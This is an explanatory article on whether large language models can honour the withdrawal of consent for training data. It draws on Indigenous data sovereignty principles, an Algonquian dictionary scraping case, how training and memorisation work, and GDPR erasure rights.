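# Withdrawing consent for training data: can large models honour it, and can anyone verify it?

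## How a text enters a model, and what one community asked to have deleted

Withdrawing consent for training data means that a person or community ends permission to use data in an AI model after someone has given or taken it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and much machine translation, learn from very large collections of text, most of which developers copy from the public web without asking anyone. Some of it comes from Indigenous peoples, who claim a right to govern data from them and about them, their lands and their knowledge. This right, called Indigenous data sovereignty, includes the power to withdraw consent. Withdrawal is hard to honour once a model has been trained, because no particular group of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's behaviour, holds a particular text. Researchers in machine unlearning try to remove the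 effect of chosen data from a trained model.

### Three requests for the same languages

A Canadian case from 2023 is a small-scale example of the problem. The Algonquian Dictionaries and Language Resources project has worked for more than 20 years with speakers of Algonquian languages, which are spoken from the Atlantic to the Rocky Mountains. It supports twelve dictionaries, verb conjugation guides, oral stories and a linguistic atlas with 25,108 sound files. In a 2024 paper, Marie-Odile Junker, the Carleton University linguist who directs the project, described three attempts to obtain this material, without naming the people or groups involved.

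Between July and October 2023, linguists at a European university asked for permission to scrape the site (copy its contents automatically). They study how word forms change, had worked mostly on Indo-European languages, and wanted Algonquian data to make their sample less one-sided. They explained their purpose and proposed a usage agreement that Junker calls restrictive and respectful of OCAP, the Canadian First Nations principles of ownership, control, access and possession. The Indigenous group still refused because of what another team had done, and the linguists left the Algonquian languages out of their research.

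That other team were computer scientists working on machine translation. Their professor had already approached organisations and Indigenous scholars active in one of the languages, who said they were not interested in machine translation at the moment. In March 2023 the professor's students contacted the project and asked for the full databases. They were told they needed the language group's permission, but went ahead without it. They extracted all of the dictionary's trilingual examples, which the public site does not offer as a set, and ran machine learning experiments on them. In October, with one of the dictionary's co-editors in attendance, they presented a conference paper that claimed a collaboration with the Indigenous group.

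The Indigenous organisations and the dictionary's four editors then signed a joint letter asking the team to delete the mined data from "all repositories, corpora, backups" and to stop using the word "collaboration".

In the third case, which involved no research, a web design company offered to improve the look of an oral stories database. It scraped the audio, text and video from the public pages and rebuilt the database, with many mistakes, on a commercial server. The Indigenous institution paid a large sum for this. Junker estimates that a tenth of that sum would have covered a proper update.

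As Junker reports it, the letter covers the places where copies of the examples are stored but does not mention the models that the team trained on them. A laboratory could have met the request as reported by emptying every repository, and its translation models would have kept working as before. Junker reports no outcome, and neither does *IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for finding Indigenous knowledge in academic literature, which cites the demand as an example of data sovereignty in practice.

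The project has since posted notices that prohibit data mining. An early version prohibited it only "without permission", but the staff dropped the phrase because they had no time to handle requests. On Blackfoot Language Resources, one of the related sites, the editors allow use for teaching and learning but forbid scraping outright. Such notices can only help with future copying.

By June 2026 people in the same field had extended the demand to models. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization*, written with the First Peoples' Cultural Council and the Endangered Languages Project, Pine (2026) calls for "free, prior, informed and continued consent", including before anyone distributes a model. The phrase adds "continued" to free, prior and informed consent, the standard in Indigenous rights law under which a people agrees freely, in advance and with full information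 to what affects it. Junker is among the contributors.

### From web page to model

Most training text comes from a crawl, an automated sweep of the web that saves a copy of each page. The nonprofit Common Crawl publishes the archives that many developers use. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's sweep collected 2.14 billion pages in two weeks.

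Deletion is not simple even at this stage, although a crawl holds separate records. Common Crawl says that it responds to removal requests, but that the size of its archive, many petabytes, makes real-time deletion "technically complex". Its director, Rich Skrenta, said the file format is "meant to be immutable", according to the trade publication PPC Land. A trade body for US publishers sent Common Crawl a cease and desist letter over its members' content, as Tobitt reported in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (2026).

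Developers then turn the crawl into a dataset. The details are secret for most leading models, but the Allen Institute for AI has published the whole process for one family. As Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues describe in *Olmo 3* (2025), the team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. They filtered out spam, adult content, very short and very long pages, pages full of symbols or repetition, and every page that a language classifier did not label as English. That left 38.8 billion. They then removed exact copies, near-copies that differ only in details such as a header, and repeated passages within documents, which brought the count to 9.7 billion. The final mix, which also included academic papers, code and other sources, drew on 3.87 billion documents.

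Both kinds of cleaning affect a community that wants its text removed. A page written wholly in Cree would probably fail an English-only filter, but a trilingual page with English glosses might pass. When several sites carried nearly the same document, the Olmo team kept the most recently crawled version. A model could therefore be trained on a copy that somebody else scraped and reposted, such as the web company's faulty copy of the oral stories. Searching the dataset for the community's own web address would miss that copy.

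A program called a tokenizer cuts the cleaned text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed list. The Olmo mix contains 5.93 trillion tokens. The training software then repeatedly takes a batch of text, has the model predict each token from the ones before it, measures the errors, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce them. For the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion weights, the team used batches of about 8 million tokens and stopped after 5.5 trillion tokens, or nearly 700,000 batches. If a dictionary contained 300,000 tokens of examples, they would fill less than 4% of one batch. Developers shuffle the data, so the examples would be scattered over many batches.

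The developers periodically save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) documents a run of 23,852 updates on a small model of the same family, with a checkpoint every 1,000 updates. The software in that run shuffles the texts once, using a recorded starting number, so a text's position in the shuffled order shows which update used it. A provider (the organisation that trains a model or offers it for use) could in principle work out when a text went in and which checkpoint predates it, but only if it kept the necessary files and logs, because the weights do not contain this information.

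Shorter phases on more selective data follow this main phase, which is called pretraining. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, usually to teach it a task or a style of answering. Small collections matter more in the later phases. Ettinger and colleagues reserve small but valuable sources for them because such sources may make little difference among the trillions of tokens in pretraining. A dictionary might enter a model in any of these phases, and Junker does not say which kind of training the translation team did.

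The last stage is release. Some providers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish open weights, which anyone can download, run and alter. The Olmo team also release the data, code and intermediate checkpoints. From the community's side, Pine objects that open licences compound the harm by letting anyone reuse language data that a company acquired without proper consent.

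### One training step, worked through

A model with only two weights is enough to see why a text leaves no entry behind. Let the weights be 0.50 and 0.20. The model multiplies each weight by an input number and adds the results, and the sum is its prediction. The inputs stand for the words so far, the target for the word that comes next. (A real model calculates a probability for every token in its list, but training adjusts its weights on the same principle.)

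The batch contains two texts. Text A, an example sentence from a dictionary, has inputs 1 and 2 and target 1.5. The model predicts 0.50 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 = 0.90, which is 0.60 too low. Text B, a news story, has inputs 2 and 1 and target 1.0. The prediction is 1.20, which is 0.20 too high.

Each text now pushes each weight in the direction that would shrink the model's error on that text. The size of the push is the error multiplied by the weight's input and by a small step size, here 0.1. The software averages the pushes over the two texts in the batch, so each text contributes half of its push.

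| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Share of text A | +0.03 | +0.06 |
| Share of text B | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| After the step | 0.51 | 0.25 |

The model still has two numbers after the step. The software saves these numbers, 0.51 and 0.25, and discards the shares. Many other batches would have produced the same pair.

If the provider had recorded text A's share of the first step, subtracting it immediately would work, but subtracting it one step later would not. Suppose the next batch is a single text C, with inputs 1 and 1 and target 1.0. The model predicts 0.76, which is 0.24 too low, and both weights rise by 0.024, to 0.534 and 0.274. With only text B's share in the first step, the weights would have been 0.48 and 0.19 before text C. The prediction would have been 0.67, the rise 0.033, and the final weights 0.513 and 0.223. Subtracting text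 A's recorded share from the actual weights gives 0.504 and 0.214. Both are 0.009 too low, because text A had changed how much the model learned from text C.

The same thing happens in Olmo 3, across 32 billion weights and hundreds of thousands of steps. Common training methods also carry running averages of past adjustments into each new step, which mixes the contributions further.

### What a model memorises and what it learns

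Models sometimes reproduce training passages word for word, even though they do not store each text as a separate entry. Researchers call this verbatim memorisation. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) counts a training sequence as memorised when the model, given the first 32 tokens, produces the next 32 exactly.

A match does not prove memorisation, though, because a good model will also complete predictable phrases it has never seen. To account for this, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, paired each of four books from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with a book by the same author that appeared after the model's training data ends. At successive points in each book, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated how likely it was to continue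 with exactly the next 50. For each pair, they used the highest probability for original prose in the newer book as the threshold, because the model could not have memorised that prose.

By this measure the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and effectively none of *Killer Instinct*. But even with 100,000 attempts per passage, a user could reliably extract only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* verbatim.

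Models reproduce ordinary web text less often. Cooper and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 32B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, on 50-token Wikipedia passages. It reproduced 0.74% of the passages in its training data and 0.04% of comparable later ones. For a dictionary that enters the training data once through a crawl, the rate is probably closer to Wikipedia's than to a bestseller's. A model could memorise much more of a dictionary that a team uses directly for fine-tuning, perhaps several times over. A community that prompts a model and gets none of its text back has learned little, because a passage can affect the weights even if the model does not reproduce it in this test.

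General learning is harder to identify. From enough trilingual examples, a model can learn which endings go with which verbs and then translate sentences that are not in any dictionary. It can keep this ability even if it cannot recite any of the examples. The ability may well matter more than recitation to people who had already refused machine translation.

*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), distinguishes between deleting a record, blocking an output and removing the record's influence on the model. Evidence that a provider has done one of these is not evidence that it has done the others. The Algonquian editors could ask for deletion because they knew who held the data, and they knew that only because the students had written to them and a colleague had attended the right conference. Most communities whose text reaches a large model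 will not find out who holds it. Can a provider carry out their withdrawal in the model itself, and can the people who withdrew check that it did?

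## Consent given and withdrawn by a people

The joint letter about the Algonquian dictionary came from Indigenous organisations and four editors, not from each speaker whose sentences the students had copied. A provider that receives such a letter has to know whether the signatories can withdraw consent for everyone else, and how much their decision covers. Indigenous organisations have published principles on the control of data since 1998. In these principles, the organisations rarely mention withdrawal explicitly, but they claim powers over the use of data that would be weak without withdrawal.

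### Whose consent it is

Collective consent is a decision that a people makes through its own institutions about something that affects it as a people. A speaker can agree to the use of her own voice, but she cannot agree for everyone who shares her language. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which advises the UN Human Rights Council, wrote in *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018) that individual members of a community cannot hold or exercise this kind of consent. It protects rights that belong to the group, and a company could defeat that purpose by collecting signatures from individuals.

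Collective consent supplements individual consent. The First Nations Centre's *OCAP* (2007), a guide for communities in Canada, uses the term "collective privacy" for the protection of a community's information, in addition to its members' own privacy rights. A recording of an elder telling a clan's story might therefore need the elder's permission to use her voice and the clan's permission to use the story.

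Consent permits a particular use of data, whereas ownership is a continuing claim to make decisions about that data. The OCAP principles start from ownership, holding that a community owns its information collectively, as a person owns her personal information. But a people may also claim a say over data that legally belongs to someone else, such as a government's health survey of that people's villages.

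Copyright covers only a specific text or recording, usually belongs to whoever wrote or recorded it, and expires. It does not cover a language, a fact or the ideas in a traditional story. A linguist who transcribed a story in 1970 may therefore hold rights that the storyteller's people do not.

Pine describes a case involving several of these permissions. Meta built text-to-speech systems for four Indigenous languages in Canada, using recordings scraped from Faith Comes By Hearing, a distributor of audio Bibles, apparently against that organisation's terms. It then released the models without the speakers' knowledge or permission. Even if Faith Comes By Hearing had agreed to the copying, Meta would still have had no consent from the speakers or their nations. Pine therefore asks companies how they obtain consent from "both data copyright holders and Indigenous communities or organizations".

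### What the principles provide

The best-known statement of free, prior and informed consent is the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. Six of its articles apply this standard, to relocation, cultural property, legislation, land, hazardous materials and development projects, but none mentions data. The closest is Article 11, under which states should provide redress, which may include restitution, for cultural and intellectual property taken without consent. This remedy fits scraped data better than data a community gave willingly and now wants back.

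In a 2018 study, the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples interpreted the UN Declaration on those rights as calling for dialogue throughout a project, from planning to follow-up, rather than agreement at "a single moment". It also said that whoever proposes a project should tell the people beforehand how reversible it is. Development Gateway's *Deep Dive on Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (2023) says most plainly that peoples that have given consent "can withdraw it at any stage".

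Several Indigenous networks have applied the standard to data. A committee for a First Nations health survey in Canada drew up OCAP in 1998, and the First Nations Information Governance Centre publishes the official definitions in *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®*. The Māori equivalent is Te Mana Raraunga's *Principles of Māori Data Sovereignty* (2018). In Australia, delegates at a national summit endorsed Maiam nayri Wingara's *Indigenous Data Sovereignty Communique* (2018).

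The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019) apply internationally. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. In 2023 the alliance added a list of twelve rights, *Indigenous Peoples' Rights in Data*.

| Text | Operative words | Is there a right to withdraw? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Declaration, as the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples reads it | Peoples "should not feel compelled to get involved or continue" | Implied |
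| OCAP, from the First Nations Information Governance Centre | Control over how information "can be stored, interpreted, used, or shared" | No mention, but control over use implies it |
| Māori principles, from Te Mana Raraunga | Control that includes "dissemination, use and reuse of Māori data" | No mention, but control over reuse implies it |
| Australian communique, from Maiam nayri Wingara | A right "to not participate in data processes inconsistent with the principles" | Implied at most |
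| CARE, from the Global Indigenous Data Alliance | Consent "in the collection and use of such data" | Silent on how consent ends |
| Twelve rights, from the Global Indigenous Data Alliance | "the possibility of requesting omission and/or erasure" | Stated, as a right to ask |

Only the 2023 list comes close to an explicit right to withdraw consent. It includes a right to request erasure, but leaves open what happens if the data holder refuses. It also includes a right to refuse "certain uses of data", under which a people could keep a dictionary online for learners but withdraw it from model training.

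The Australian wording applies only to processes that conflict with the principles, and it may cover a refusal to join but not a decision to leave. Five years later, Maiam nayri Wingara's *Indigenous Data Governance Communique* (2023) changed the phrase to a right "to abstain from participating", which does not settle whether the right covers leaving. Te Mana Raraunga's principles contain a more promising clause, under which Māori decide which data is open and which is restricted. Moving a collection from open to restricted would amount to a withdrawal.

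OCAP relies on possession, which the First Nations Information Governance Centre calls "the mechanism by which ownership can be asserted and protected". A nation that holds the only copy of its data can end a use by cutting off access, and hardly needs a separate right to withdraw. It loses this protection once a provider has copied the data and trained on it. The First Nations Centre's guide also describes a "right to dissent", a clause in research agreements that lets a partner publish its disagreement next to the results but not stop the research.

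The principles also cover data that outsiders already hold. The First Nations Centre applies collective privacy to existing government and academic databases, and the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) extends CARE to "previously collected data". The alliance treats CARE as a minimum and gives priority to a community's own rules where these exist.

Few of these rights have legal force. The First Nations Information Governance Centre explains that OCAP exists largely because no Western law recognises a community's rights in its information. Kukutai (2023), in *Indigenous data sovereignty*, found few regulatory mechanisms anywhere that let Indigenous peoples control their information directly. New Zealand had a Māori governance model for public agencies, but the agencies had not fully implemented it.

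### Statements on AI

The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples' draft study, *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025), defines Indigenous data as any data that is "about, from or may affect Indigenous Peoples". This includes a census, an old ethnography or a tourist's blog post about a ceremony. The experts want Indigenous sovereignty to extend to AI models, and they ask companies to respect Indigenous governance in matters that include data repatriation and generative AI. They do not mention withdrawal. A draft resolution before the UN Human Rights Council (2025) that October merely takes note of the study.

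Pine's paper of June 2026 is more specific about models. It includes demands that consent continue throughout a project, that community collaborators own both data and models "entirely", and that nobody release either as open source without clear consent from a community language authority. The paper contains no explicit demand for deletion, but a community that holds the only copy of a speech model might not need one, since it can stop running the model. Ownership is a realistic demand only for models that a company builds with a community, because no single people could own a general model trained on trillions of tokens from many peoples.

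In September 2026, the United Nations magazine *UN Chronicle* published an article calling for consent throughout "the entire life cycle of AI design, deployment, evaluation and revision" (United Nations, 2026). The magazine attaches a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own, so this is not a UN position. Taken literally, the proposal would require a provider to ask again before training a successor model on the same dataset, which is when leaving out a people's data would be easiest.

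A provider can ask for consent only if it knows which data is Indigenous. *Recommended Practice for Provenance of Indigenous Peoples' Data* (2025), from the engineering standards body IEEE, sets common parameters for recording this. The standard covers historical collections as well as new data, according to the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *IEEE Provenance*. A provider could use such a record to find out whom to ask and which files to remove, but many web pages have no record attached.

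### The Havasupai blood samples

The usual precedent for withdrawal is the case of the Havasupai Tribe, who live in the Grand Canyon and have high rates of diabetes. From 1990, researchers at Arizona State University took blood samples from members of the tribe, who understood that the research was about diabetes. The consent form was much broader, and researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. The migration research contradicted the tribe's own account of its origins. A tribal member learned of the other uses at a doctoral presentation at the university in 2003, and the tribe and some of its members sued.

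The parties settled in April 2010. The university's governing board paid $700,000 to 41 members, returned the remaining blood samples and promised other help. Because of the settlement, no court ruled that a tribe may withdraw consent for its members' samples. The case has still had wide influence. Kukutai cites it as a prominent example of unethical research, and the First Nations Information Governance Centre lists it among the studies that explain the need for OCAP.

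Returning the samples worked because they were separate objects. The university could find the vials in a freezer and hand them over, tribal members could see them leave, and nobody could then run another test on that blood. A text file is different because a provider can return it and keep a copy. Trained weights hold no separate entry for any text, so they contain nothing like a vial that a provider could return.

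The settlement also left in place the papers that researchers had already published from the blood samples. What a model learns from data is more like those papers than like the blood, but a paper's findings are fixed, whereas anyone with access to a model can keep using what it learned to produce new sentences in a language or new speech in a voice.

### Six demands

The principles, the statements on AI and the Havasupai settlement together suggest what a people would ask of a provider when withdrawing consent, though no single document lists all of it.

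1. The people decides who speaks for it. The provider accepts a withdrawal from the institution that the people has chosen, and does not look for a more agreeable representative.
2. The withdrawal covers data from the people and data about it, including copies that governments, universities, companies and other websites hold.
3. It also covers what the provider has made from the data, such as cleaned datasets, models and synthetic voices.
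4. The provider returns the data, with the labels and notes that make it usable, and then deletes its own copies.
5. The people keeps control afterwards. The provider does not train on the data again, pass it on or collect it a second time without a new decision, and the people can allow some uses while refusing others.
6. The provider shows the people that it has done all this, with evidence that the people can judge for itself.

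The Expert Mechanism's 2018 study firmly supports the demand about representation, because it lets peoples determine which institutions and leaders represent them. The Declaration's article on restitution and the alliance's "right to reclaim" also firmly support the return of data.

Deciding which data a people has rights over is more difficult. The State of Open Data, a reference work on the open-data movement, describes Indigenous governance rights as applying "regardless of where the data is held or by whom". But data about a people also includes a historian's book on a treaty, a court judgment and a newspaper's criticism of a tribal council. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples concedes in its 2025 draft that these rights cannot apply uniformly to all types of data and data holders. A people's claim is probably strongest for its own recordings and texts, and weakest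 for what others have written about its public affairs.

The wording on derived products is ambiguous. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance claims a right to reclaim "data outputs" and to share in the benefits from derivatives, and Pine claims ownership of models, but neither asks a provider to destroy a model. Some communities may insist on removal, while others may prefer payment, a share of control or a block on certain outputs, so a provider would have to ask each community what it wants.

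Proof of removal has the least support. The alliance's right to know covers tracking where data goes and who has had access to it, but not evidence that it has been removed. The best argument for requiring proof comes from the Expert Mechanism's 2018 study, which requires those who seek consent to give a people accurate information in a form and language that it understands. It would be odd to require less when consent is withdrawn. By that standard, a statistical report that only the provider's engineers can follow would not be enough.

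### Hard cases

Suppose a nation's council withdraws a collection of stories and one storyteller wants hers to stay in the model. The Expert Mechanism reserves consent for the group, whereas CARE recognises both collective and individual rights to consent. Te Mana Raraunga wants collective and individual rights balanced, with collective rights prevailing "in some contexts". One reasonable rule would require permission from both the group and the individual, so that either could end the data's use. The storyteller could then withdraw her own contribution against the council's wishes, but could not keep it in the model once the council had withdrawn the collection. Te Mana Raraunga's wording might support a stronger rule, under which the group could also keep an individual's data in the model against her wishes. Data protection law, where it applies, gives her rights that the council cannot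 waive.

Members may also disagree about whether the council speaks for them. Te Mana Raraunga refers its readers to *Free Prior and Informed Consent*, a manual by the UN's food agency, FAO, which describes the involvement of the whole community, including women, the elderly and the young, as essential. A provider could reasonably ask how a community reached its decision, but letting it reject the decision because too few people took part would give it an easy way to stall. Pine asks companies how they verify that the speakers who work with them have the authority to share their community's information. A company that accepted one consultant's agreement would have little basis for requiring a community-wide vote on withdrawal.

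The principles do not resolve conflicts over knowledge that several peoples share. Neighbouring peoples often tell versions of the same story or use the same plant medicine. If one people withdraws its version and another agrees to leave its own in, the advice to follow local rules does not help, because each people has its own rules. If one people's refusal bound everyone, that people would have power over its neighbour's stories. It is fairer to let each people control only its own members' records, but the model could then still learn the story from the neighbour's version. No method of deleting records would solve this, because the neighbour has consented to the use of the remaining record.

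A practical advantage of collective consent is that a people can still withdraw it after the speaker has died. Pine reports that communities are worried about AI tools that impersonate their members, especially those who have passed away. It is less clear whether the family or the nation should decide, and how much the speaker's own wishes count if she made the recordings for everyone to hear. The withdrawal may also be temporary. Many Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities restrict the names, images and voices of people who have died, in some cases only during a period of mourning. An archive can take a recording offline and restore it a year later. A model provider would have to remove the recording's effect from the model and later train it back in.

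Withdrawal can also deprive a people of software in its language. A speech recogniser for a language with few recordings may depend on one collection, and without it learners could lose dictation or subtitles, even if they had no part in the decision. Pine gives some reason to think that the loss would often be small. To the authors' knowledge, almost no AI technology can currently reach English-level quality in any Indigenous language, and poor software can do more harm than none. US emergency services have sent Alaska Native communities "unintelligible" information, apparently translated by AI.

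The community should still know what it would lose before it decides. It might ask to be given the model instead of having it deleted, or it might withdraw from a general model and build its own, as the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media did for speech recognition.

### Objections from open data and from people who want to be included

Advocates of open data want research data to be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable (FAIR). The First Nations Centre recorded objections to OCAP in 2007, mainly from researchers and government representatives outside First Nations. Some regarded it as an obstacle to research. Others argued that knowledge belongs to nobody, so anyone may collect it, and others appealed to academic freedom.

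The centre replied that the right to refuse research includes the right to accept it on better terms. It pointed out that some scientists refuse to share their data even with the people who supplied it. It added that Canadian law already limits what researchers may do with personal data and intellectual property.

These replies work well against the claim that all data should be free to collect, but less well against complaints about withdrawal after the data has been used. Other people may have built on the data in good faith, and they cannot repeat their analyses once it is gone. The principles set no time limit and make no exception for finished work. One answer is to end further use but let published results stand, as the Havasupai papers did. This would protect a model less than it seems to, because continuing to offer the model is further use.

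The Global Indigenous Data Alliance presents CARE as a complement to FAIR and does not reject openness, but it objects that open-data principles promote sharing while "ignoring power differentials and historical contexts". The abstract of the paper *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* describes a tension that Indigenous communities feel between protecting their rights and supporting open data and machine learning.

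People who want their communities included in training data worry instead about being misrepresented. According to the United Nations article, AI may reduce thousands of distinct communities to a few stereotypes if its training data represents them poorly. Withdrawal could make this worse. If a people removes its own stories and recordings while travel writing and old ethnographies stay in, the model will be left with what outsiders wrote. Some communities are deliberately contributing data. Speakers of Formosan languages, the Indigenous languages of Taiwan, are helping to build speech data through Mozilla's Common Voice project, according to the same article.

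The usual reply is that inclusion and control belong together. The Expert Mechanism's 2025 draft encourages states and companies to invest in Indigenous-led AI, and Pine advises communities that want to use the technology. A right to withdraw may even make inclusion easier, because a people risks less by sharing data that it can take back. But this holds only if the provider can remove the data from a trained model. If it cannot, consent is informed only if the provider discloses this before the people decides.

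## What data protection law grants when consent is withdrawn

European law gives individuals enforceable data rights of a kind that Indigenous peoples mostly lack. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, gives "natural persons", meaning human beings rather than companies or institutions, control over their personal data. Personal data is any information about an identified or identifiable person, such as a recording of a named speaker or a web page about her. National regulators enforce these rights and can fine organisations that ignore them.

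### Withdrawal, erasure and objection

Under Article 7(3), a person may withdraw consent at any time, and the organisation must make withdrawing as easy as consenting. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. Processing covers almost anything an organisation does with data, including storing it.

Suppose a speaker agrees in March that a company may train a speech recogniser on her recordings. The company trains the model in June, and she withdraws her consent in September. The June training remains lawful, but the company can no longer rely on her consent to train on the recordings again or even to keep them, because storing them after September is new processing that needs its own legal basis. The same applies to running the model if its weights contain her personal data. Otherwise, her withdrawal affects only the recordings.

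Article 17, the right to erasure, lets a person demand deletion on certain grounds. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* that withdrawn consent is one of them, but only where "there is no other lawful basis". A person can also demand deletion if the organisation no longer needs the data or processed it unlawfully, or if the person has successfully objected to the processing. Exceptions include freedom of expression, legal claims, and research that erasure would seriously impair.

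Most people whose text was used to train a large language model never gave consent, so they have none to withdraw. Developers often rely on a different legal basis, legitimate interests. To use it, a developer must have a lawful and specific interest, need the data to pursue that interest, and show that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne accepted this basis when it refused a consumer organisation's request to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The application was urgent, so the court made only a preliminary assessment.

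If a developer relies on legitimate interests to use a person's data, she can object under Article 21, but she must give reasons that relate to her own situation. The developer must then stop using her data unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that override her interests, or needs the data for legal claims. An objection resembles a withdrawal of consent, except that the developer can contest it. Only an objection to direct marketing is unconditional.

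### Whether the weights contain personal data

The best-known argument that large language models do not store personal data is in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, the German city-state's regulator. A tokenizer splits the name Mia Müller into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". None of these pieces identifies anyone, and the commissioner argues that the links the model learns between them don't either. The commissioner contrasts them with information that the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, which serve to identify a particular person or something that person owns.

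The commissioner acknowledges that researchers have extracted personal details from models. But under the court's case law, information is personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. The commissioner doubts that extraction meets this condition, because it takes expertise and access to the training data, and may be illegal in Germany.

On this view, a person can demand that a chatbot operator erase the prompts and answers it stores, but not anything in the model. An organisation may also use a model that another company trained unlawfully. Denmark's regulator had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, when it compared a model to a statistical report.

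The national regulators' joint body took a different position that December. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), wrote that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights in mathematical form. Regulators should therefore decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. It is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely:

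- that somebody could extract personal data about the people in the training data
- that somebody could obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident.

The regulator must consider every means that the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and the provider must supply evidence. Some models can never pass this test, such as the board's example of a model fine-tuned on one person's recordings to mimic her voice. That example would cover a synthetic voice made from a living elder's stories.

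The board's technical argument is stronger. A computer also stores a name as separate characters, but the name is still there. The test is whether the model can put the pieces back in the right order, and Cooper and colleagues' results for novels show that it sometimes can, over long passages. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, argue that all large language models memorise some of their training data, so a model trained on personal data remains subject to the GDPR after training.

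Hamburg's argument is stronger for a person who appears only once on the web. A model probably cannot reproduce her details, and a regulator applying the board's test might also find that the model holds no personal data about her.

A more serious limit for withdrawal is that the board's test covers only what someone can learn from the model about identifiable people, not what else the model learned from their data. A translation model that learned verb endings from a speaker's sentences could count as anonymous under this test. The GDPR would then not apply to running the model, even if the company had trained it unlawfully. A regulator could still penalise the training.

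Two copyright rulings from November 2025 dealt with a similar question, whether a model's weights contain copies of its training data. In Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the High Court in London held that an image generator's weights were not an "infringing copy", because the model did not store any of the photographs. A week later, the Regional Court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters. Simple prompts had produced the lyrics of nine songs, and the court held that the model contained copies of them, although only as numerical values.

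These rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich court had evidence that the model reproduced the lyrics, while the London court found that the model stored no copies. Both rulings fit the board's approach of examining each model individually. They suggest that the Algonquian dictionary's copyright holders would have a better case if they could get the translation model to reproduce the dictionary's examples.

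### How far a provider must go

Even if a model contains someone's personal data, it is unclear how much the provider must do to remove it. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) compares the guidance of the French regulator, CNIL, with legal scholarship. CNIL expects a provider to look for the person's data in the model itself, since the training data does not show what the model has retained. But it also considers that providers generally cannot do this today, and a provider that demonstrates it cannot may decline the request. Grasshoff and colleagues warn that a broad reading of this guidance would create a "dangerous loophole".

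CNIL considers retraining very costly and says a provider "may in principle" reject a request for it. Juliussen and colleagues, legal scholars whom Grasshoff and colleagues cite, argue instead that Article 17 entitles a person to request full retraining because it is the only method with a proven guarantee.

CNIL's approach is more realistic for a single request. If one person's objection obliged a provider to repeat a training run that cost many millions of euros, providers would contest every objection. But CNIL's approach also lets providers benefit from their own decision to train in a way that makes removal expensive. The cost of retraining matters less if many people make requests at once, because a single run could serve them all. A community that coordinates its members' requests may therefore have a stronger argument than any member would alone.

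Passing a model on makes erasure harder still. A provider that has shared personal data must tell the recipients about an erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. But companies adapt, combine and redistribute models, and Grasshoff and colleagues point out that these companies rarely know who is more than one step away in the chain. If a speaker complains to the company behind an app, that company may be the fourth to hold a model that someone else trained on her recordings.

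### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would have recognised AI development as a possible legitimate interest and given people an unconditional right to object, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*. The Council, which represents the member states, was divided. A compromise text from May 2026 deleted the clause on legitimate interests, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The position the Council agreed on 21 October restores it.

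Under this text, a company could use personal data to develop and run AI models without consent, on the basis of legitimate interests. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German analysis, notes that the company would still have to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned, and that the existing, conditional right to object under Article 21 would still apply. The Council therefore appears to have dropped the unconditional right. The privacy organisation noyb, in *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies* (2026), objects that these safeguards would apply even if the text did not mention them. noyb expects companies' interests to prevail almost automatically.

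None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026), and negotiations between the institutions will follow. If the final law keeps the clause, developers will have even less reason to ask for consent, and Article 7(3) will rarely apply to large models.

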